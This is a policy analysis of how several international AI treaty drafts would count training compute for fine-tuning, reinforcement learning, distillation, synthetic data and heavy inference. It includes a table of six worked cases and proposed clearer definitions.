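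Even a doubling of research speed would matter a good deal for the drafts that limit compute. MIRI cites a threefold yearly fall in the compute needed for a given capability. If AI doubled the speed of the research behind it, the fall would be ninefold. A limit of 10^24 FLOP left unchanged for two years would then allow what once took 8.1 × 10^25 FLOP, compared with 9 × 10^24 at MIRI's rate. MIRI's agreement also keeps legal every model that exists when it takes effect. MIRI wrote that clause with the models of August 2025 in mind. If governments signed the agreement now, the clause would protect the models that are helping to speed up research at Anthropic, and only the agreement's separate ban on research would restrict their use for that purpose.

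On balance, the claim holds for one kind of inference, where a leading company uses its best models to develop better ones. The evidence for a large effect is recent and comes mainly from one company, but the possible effect on training limits is big enough that a new draft should address it. The evidence does not support limiting inference in general.

### The case for leaving inference free

Most inference has nothing to do with AI research. OpenAI cites its use in scientific discovery, new businesses, the search for treatments and defence against cyberattacks. The company has a commercial interest in these uses, but the benefits are real, and cyber defence bears directly on safety. Anthropic found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems during the delay, and Parekh reports that its own models did much of the finding. A cap on total inference would have restricted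 that work along with other uses. It would also take away what several treaty drafts offer countries in return for giving up large training runs.

A rule based on purpose spares harmless uses, but someone has to read the work to apply it. A student debugging a small training program with a chatbot and an engineer improving a frontier model may send very similar requests. To tell them apart, an inspector would need the surrounding files, the size of the project and some idea of who is asking. Applying the rule to the public would mean monitoring the private work of a very large number of people to find a few violators, who could switch to a downloaded model on their own chips.

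The rule would be much less intrusive if it covered only a handful of companies and only what their own staff and agents do. Those companies already keep records of their internal computing, and Anthropic has agreed to have evaluators inside. Customers could go on using released models without anyone reading their questions. The weakness is that customers also do AI research. Anthropic has promised only that it will not itself use a new model for capability research in the first 14 days. If it released a model within that time, a rival could buy access and start using it for such research at once. This can't happen at present because Anthropic has paused general releases of new frontier models, but a law would need to keep a new model off the market for at least as long as its developer had to wait before using it for capability research.

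## How the drafts would classify six real workloads

The 2023 compute cap treaty, *A Narrow Path*, *Keep the Future Human* and MIRI's November 2025 agreement all set numerical limits, but they count different things. The six cases below are ordinary kinds of AI work. The second is DeepSeek-R1, and the others use illustrative round numbers.

1. A hospital fine-tunes an existing model with 400 billion parameters on 100 million tokens of its own letters. The model took 4 × 10^25 FLOP to train. The fine-tuning takes 6 × (4 × 10^11) × 10^8, or 2.4 × 10^20.
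2. DeepSeek turns its V3 base model, which took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, into the reasoning model R1, mostly through reinforcement learning (RL).
3. A developer puts an existing model through three rounds of RL, a few months apart. The model took 8 × 10^23 FLOP, and each round takes 8 × 10^22.
4. A developer trains a new, small model with 5 × 10^23 FLOP on text from a larger existing model, which took 2 × 10^25.
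5. An existing model with 70 billion parameters, trained with 7 × 10^23 FLOP, writes a trillion tokens of training text. This takes 1.4 × 10^23 FLOP. The developer keeps the best fifth and trains a new 8-billion-parameter model on it, which takes 9.6 × 10^21.
6. A researcher runs the same 70-billion-parameter model on one problem, with a million attempts of 100,000 tokens each. This takes 1.4 × 10^22 FLOP and changes no parameters. On 2,000 H100s at a tenth of their rated speed, it takes about 20 hours.

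In the table, "monitored" means any requirement short of a ban, such as safeguards, a report, an approval or a licence. Existing models are those that predate the draft. Limits on computing speed depend on the cluster, so the table applies them only to the last case. The table treats operations at every precision alike, although the 2023 treaty defines them as 32-bit. It uses the treaty paper's November 2023 text, not the revised version Miotti posted in September 2025. For *A Narrow Path*, it uses the thresholds and licences that Koopmanschap and Barten list.

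| Case | 2023 treaty | *A Narrow Path* | *Keep the Future Human* | MIRI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Small fine-tune | 4 × 10^25 FLOP: banned | 2.4 × 10^20 FLOP: monitored if capability rises | 4 × 10^25 FLOP: monitored | 2.4 × 10^20 FLOP: free |
| 2. R1's RL | Over 3 × 10^24 FLOP: banned | Over 3 × 10^24 FLOP: monitored, because capability rises | Over 3 × 10^24 FLOP: free | About 3 × 10^22 to 10^23 FLOP: probably monitored |
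| 3. Three rounds of RL | 8 × 10^22 FLOP each, or 1.04 × 10^24 with the base: unclear | The same counts: monitored, because capability rises | 1.04 × 10^24 FLOP: free | 8 × 10^22 FLOP each, or 2.4 × 10^23 together: unclear |
| 4. Distillation | 5 × 10^23 FLOP, or 2 × 10^25 with the teacher: unclear | The same counts: unclear | 2 × 10^25 FLOP: monitored | 5 × 10^23 FLOP: monitored |
| 5. Synthetic data | 9.6 × 10^21 FLOP, or 1.5 × 10^23 with the writing: monitored | The same counts: free | 8.5 × 10^23 FLOP: free | 9.6 × 10^21 FLOP, or 1.5 × 10^23 with the writing: unclear |
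| 6. Heavy inference | 7 × 10^23 FLOP for the model: monitored | 2 × 10^18 FLOP/s: monitored | 2 × 10^18 FLOP/s: monitored | No training: free, on monitored chips |

The results for *Keep the Future Human* are based only on compute. An appendix also sorts systems by autonomy, generality and intelligence. A system strong in any two of these must be registered before training and have a safety case and independent audits before deployment, however little compute it used. The appendix gives GPT-4 as an example of strong generality and o3 of strong intelligence. A general reasoning model such as R1 could well be strong in both, so it might have to be registered even though its compute is too low to require a report.

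### The hospital's fine-tune

The hospital's fine-tuning adds 0.0006% to the compute already used to train the model, but the four drafts classify it in three or four different ways. The 2023 treaty bans the resulting model because it bans the base model, regardless of how the fine-tuning is counted. MIRI's agreement counts only the fine-tuning run, which is well below the 10^22 FLOP threshold for approval. *Keep the Future Human* adds the run to the base model's compute, so the hospital would have to report a total of 4 × 10^25 FLOP, nearly all of it used by another company. But the proposal's separate duty to register applies to "training runs" above 10^25 FLOP, and the hospital's run is far below that.

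Under *A Narrow Path*, whether the hospital needs a licence depends on whether learning to write discharge letters in the house style makes its model more capable. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, cite research suggesting that fine-tuning mostly adjusts abilities a model already has, although it can considerably improve performance on narrow tasks. The hospital probably needs no licence if "capability" means general capability, but if the term also covers narrow skills such as writing letters, almost every fine-tune needs one.

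### DeepSeek-R1 and the post-training limit

DeepSeek published chip-hours for R1 but no total in FLOP. The 147,000 hours also cover R1-Zero, the experimental model that came first. Suppose each chip has a rated speed of 9.9 × 10^14 FLOP/s at 16-bit precision, the same as an H100, and achieves a fraction u of it. The total is then

147,000 × 3,600 × (9.9 × 10^14) × u ≈ 5.2 × 10^23 × u.

This reaches MIRI's post-training limit of 10^23 FLOP when u is 19%. Denain and Wu assume u is 5–20% for RL, so the compute is below the limit for nearly all of their range.

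The right-hand columns below leave out rollouts, which are assumed to have taken 70% of the time. This is the low end of the range in the studies Gholipour and colleagues collected.

| Share of rated speed | All chip-hours | Result under MIRI | Updates only | Result under MIRI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.6 × 10^22 FLOP | Approval | 7.9 × 10^21 FLOP | Free |
| 10% | 5.2 × 10^22 FLOP | Approval | 1.6 × 10^22 FLOP | Approval |
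| 20% | 1.05 × 10^23 FLOP | Banned | 3.1 × 10^22 FLOP | Approval |
| 40% | 2.1 × 10^23 FLOP | Banned | 6.3 × 10^22 FLOP | Approval |
| 100% | 5.2 × 10^23 FLOP | Banned | 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP | Banned |

Without rollouts, the work stays under the limit at any realistic speed. At the slowest speed it would not even need approval, but that speed is the least likely for updates, which usually keep chips busier than rollouts do.

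As a partial check, counting tokens gives at most about 6.2 × 10^22 FLOP for R1-Zero, or 4.7 × 10^22 without the rollouts. This excludes R1's own training, but both methods suggest that the most likely result is approval and no ban. If R1-Zero and R1 count as separate runs, a ban is even less likely.

A cautious inspector could easily find R1 over the limit instead. Scher and colleagues assume a "realistic but optimistic" chip speed for unmonitored clusters, and multiplying that speed by R1's hours gives five times the limit. Their definition of FLOP refers to operations "done", so the inspector should use the speed the chips actually achieved, but would need measurements from the developer to know it.

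Under the other three drafts, R1's classification is the same whether or not rollouts count, because the base model accounts for nearly all the compute. Counting them could change the result for a much larger model. Suppose a developer uses 5.5 × 10^26 FLOP on pretraining and the same amount on RL, and trains once on everything the model writes. The total is 1.1 × 10^27 FLOP, which exceeds the 10^27 limit in both *A Narrow Path* and *Keep the Future Human*. Rollouts are a quarter of the RL operations, so leaving them out reduces the total to 9.6 × 10^26, which is under the limit. The definition in *Keep the Future Human* clearly includes rollouts, but the list of thresholds for *A Narrow Path* doesn't settle whether they count.

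If any of the OpenAI answers in V3's pretraining data came from GPT-4, a literal application of Aguirre's count would add GPT-4's 2 × 10^25 FLOP to R1's total, and R1 would then need a report.

### Three rounds of reinforcement learning

Developers have ordinary reasons to train in rounds. They find a weakness, collect new problems and continue. DeepSeek alternated fine-tuning and RL when it made R1.

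If the 2023 treaty adds the rounds to the base model, the first two are legal but the third is illegal, because it raises the total from 9.6 × 10^23 to 1.04 × 10^24 FLOP. If MIRI's agreement adds together all post-training done since it took effect, the second round is illegal, because it brings that total to 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP. If either draft counts each run separately, all three rounds are legal under that draft with the necessary safeguards or approval. The wording of the 2023 treaty favours adding the rounds, while MIRI's Article IV favours counting them separately. *Keep the Future Human* is the only one of the four drafts whose definition is unambiguous.

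Model expansion, a related technique, falls between pretraining and post-training. A developer adds untrained parameters to a trained model and continues training the larger one. Pistillo and Villalobos report that this uses 20–76% less compute than training the larger model from scratch. Under MIRI's definitions, expanding an old model is post-training, which has a limit of 10^23 FLOP. If the model is new, the developer could reasonably call the expansion more pretraining, which has a limit of 10^24 FLOP.

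### Distillation and synthetic data

The fourth and fifth cases both involve training a student model on text from a teacher model, but they raise separate questions. One is whether the compute used to train the teacher counts towards the student's total, and the other is whether the compute used to generate the text does.

*Keep the Future Human* counts the teacher's training compute as well as the student's. In the fourth case, the teacher's 2 × 10^25 FLOP makes the student reportable, although the student's own training used only a fortieth of that. The 2023 treaty's phrase "required to develop" could include the teacher's compute, since the developer could not have made this student without the teacher, but it could equally mean only the compute the developer used. The treaty also bans using the teacher, so the student would have to be trained on text the teacher had already generated.

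Rollouts fit MIRI's definition of a training run fairly well, because generating text and updating the model alternate within one process. A store of text that a model generated months earlier fits it badly, even though the chips did the same operations. In the fifth case, this difference determines whether the run needs approval. Training the new model takes just under 10^22 FLOP, which needs no approval, but generating the text took almost fifteen times as much compute. Counting only the fifth of the text that the developer kept would still bring the total to 3.8 × 10^22 FLOP, and officials would have to approve the run.

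MIRI's approval process partly makes up for this. In the fourth case, officials reviewing the training data would see the teacher's text and could refuse the run if distillation was not on the list of permitted techniques. Neither check would cover the fifth case unless the writing counts.

### A million attempts at one problem

No draft adds the compute used in the sixth case to the model's training total, and none directly limits the number of attempts. The 2023 treaty bases its safeguards on how much compute was used to train the model, so it would require the same safeguards for a single attempt. *A Narrow Path* and *Keep the Future Human* base their rules for this case on the cluster's speed. On 50 H100s, the same work would take about a month and fall below both the licensing and reporting thresholds for speed. MIRI's agreement allows the work but requires the 2,000 chips to be in a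 declared facility, where inspectors can confirm that they are not training anything.

Pistillo and Villalobos recommend treating a model as over the compute threshold if its extra inference can replace enough additional training to put it over. They estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times the normal compute on a request can replace about a hundredfold increase in training compute, and that gains usually level off beyond that. In mathematics and programming, using 100,000 to a million times the normal compute can replace a thousandfold to ten-thousandfold increase in training compute.

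The rule needs a higher baseline for normal inference. For a model trained with 10^24 FLOP, it sets the baseline at about 10^11 FLOP per request, which by the usual rule of thumb is roughly enough for one token. An ordinary 1,000-token answer would exceed that a thousandfold, and the rule would treat the model as if it had taken 10^26 FLOP to train. The worked example also gives the increase from 10^11 to 10^15 as three orders of magnitude, when it is four.

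If a treaty defined a normal answer as 10,000 tokens, the million attempts would use ten million times the normal compute, which is beyond the range of their estimates. If the gains had levelled off, the 70-billion-parameter model would count as 7 × 10^25 FLOP for most questions but as between 7 × 10^26 and 7 × 10^27 for mathematics. It could therefore be legal under Aguirre's cap for a history question but illegal for a proof. Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledge that enforcement would be difficult, because hundreds of models are large enough for this to matter. A separate rule for inference, based on the cluster or the purpose of the work, would be easier to apply.

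### Clearer wording

Existing laws have settled some of these questions. California's SB 53, as the Carnegie Endowment describes it, counts compute from later fine-tuning and RL together with pretraining compute. A treaty with the same rule would add up the compute from the three rounds in the third case. Because the rule names RL, it is hard to argue that rollouts are ordinary inference, but a draft should state explicitly that they are not.

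The EU's AI Act counts "cumulative" training compute. Pistillo and Villalobos quote its Recital 111, which covers "activities and methods that are intended to enhance the capabilities of the model" before deployment, including synthetic data generation. The Act would therefore count the compute used to generate data in the fifth case, and the European Commission's 2025 guidelines also count discarded text. The limit to activities before deployment is less suitable for a treaty, since developers often continue RL after they release a model. The guidelines also exclude the training of a parent model in distillation, so they would not count the teacher's training in the fourth case.

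A cumulative count still needs a rule for when someone who modifies a model takes on duties. Pistillo and Villalobos recommend counting fine-tuning once it exceeds 15% of the original training compute, "in one instance or in the aggregate". They derive the figure from the Chinchilla experiments, in which prediction error falls roughly in proportion to compute raised to the power −0.15. Random variation in the error is about 1%, so they require a 2% fall to be confident that the model has improved. That takes 0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144 times the original compute, an increase of 14.4%, which they round up to 15%.

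The European Commission sets its threshold at a third of the original compute instead of 15%. Each of the three rounds in the third case uses 10% of the original compute, for a total of 30%. The 15% rule would count them only because it adds them up. A company that did the same work on another company's model would stay just below the European threshold.

Both percentages work well for the hospital but badly for R1. Even assuming the chips ran at 20% of their rated speed, R1's post-training used only about 3% as much compute as V3's pretraining, yet RL alone made R1-Zero far better at mathematics. The 15% figure measures how much more pretraining a model needs to predict text noticeably better, and RL can improve reasoning with much less compute. Pistillo and Villalobos mention a similar exception, in which fine-tuning with 0.1–1% of the original compute greatly improved a model. A treaty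 meant to limit capability should therefore use an absolute amount of compute for RL, as MIRI does, and keep a percentage for other fine-tuning.

Pistillo and Villalobos offer two rules for distillation. A student model could take on the duties of any teacher above the threshold, or the threshold could be ten times lower for students. The first rule would cover the student in the fourth case under every draft. The second would cover it under MIRI's ban, where the threshold would fall to 10^23 FLOP, but not under the licence in *A Narrow Path*, where it would fall to 10^24 FLOP.

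The evidence for the factor of ten is mixed. It includes students that are seven or ten times smaller than their teachers, but they may not perform as well. In the charted comparison at equal performance, the best distilled models needed 60% less compute, a factor of two and a half. The first rule doesn't depend on such an estimate and is the better choice for a treaty, provided it applies only to text that a developer deliberately obtained from a model.

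A clearer definition for a treaty could combine these rules:

1. A model's training compute is the total of all operations that set or changed its parameters, including those of any model it inherits parameters from, whoever carried them out and however many runs they took.
2. The total includes operations that a model performs to produce rollouts or other training text, whether or not the developer keeps the text.
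3. Developers count operations performed, using measured chip speeds where they estimate from hours.
4. A model that a developer deliberately trains on another model's outputs has at least the same duties as that other model.
5. Models that predate the treaty have a separate allowance for all later post-training combined.
6. Running a model for any other purpose does not add to the total, and a separate article governs it.

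With MIRI's numbers, the hospital could still fine-tune, because its run uses a tiny part of the allowance. R1 would need approval if its chips averaged less than 19% of their rated speed. The second round of RL in the third case would be illegal, and the developer in the fifth case would need approval. MIRI's draft doesn't settle whether the student model in the fourth case would be legal, since its teacher is legal only because it is old. The draft could ban such student models or give them the same allowance as other changes to old models.

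### The cost of counting more

Broad counting requires records that many developers don't have. The hospital can calculate its own 2.4 × 10^20 FLOP from the number of tokens, but only the original developer knows how much compute went into the base model. Pistillo and Villalobos noted at the end of 2024 that Hugging Face listed over a million models, more than 80,000 of them modified versions of Meta's Llama. If the original developer publishes its figure, everyone who builds on the model can add their own compute to it. Otherwise they each have to estimate it, and their estimates will differ.

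Distillation needs more paperwork because the developer must also record which models supplied the text. *Keep the Future Human* suggests "attested training", in which training produces cryptographic proof of the code, data and compute behind a model. A developer could share that proof without sharing the data. Attestation would not help with older models or with text from the open web. A treaty could exempt web text that can be shown to have existed before a fixed date, set at a time when language models still wrote very little of it.

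Counting a teacher model's compute towards each student's total also counts the same operations more than once. If ten companies distil models from the teacher in the fourth case, its 2 × 10^25 FLOP appears in ten totals. This is harmless when a limit applies to each model separately, but a government that added up the reports would count 2 × 10^26 FLOP of training that never took place. Reports should therefore list inherited compute separately from new compute. A draft should also not combine Aguirre's method with the tenfold lower threshold for students, because both adjust for the same advantage.

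The burden on small developers depends mainly on where the threshold is. Pistillo and Villalobos argue that their 15% rule would spare small developers, since 15% of a 10^26 FLOP training run costs over $15 million. The treaties' thresholds are much lower. MIRI puts the cost of a 10^24 FLOP run at about $1 million, so 15% of that run would cost around $150,000, and 10^22 FLOP would cost about $10,000. A university group or a small company can afford either. Counting synthetic data would cover more small developers, as the fifth case shows, because a group that trains a small model may use most of its compute to generate the training text.

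The vetoed Californian bill SB 1047 gave small changes a separate status. If someone fine-tuned a model above 10^26 FLOP with less than 3 × 10^25 FLOP, the result was a "covered model derivative", and only heavier fine-tuning produced a new covered model. A treaty could do something similar at a lower level. For instance, someone who adds less than 10^21 FLOP to a legal model might only have to record which model they used. The hospital would be well within that limit, which is enough to fine-tune a 70-billion-parameter model on about 2.4 billion tokens.
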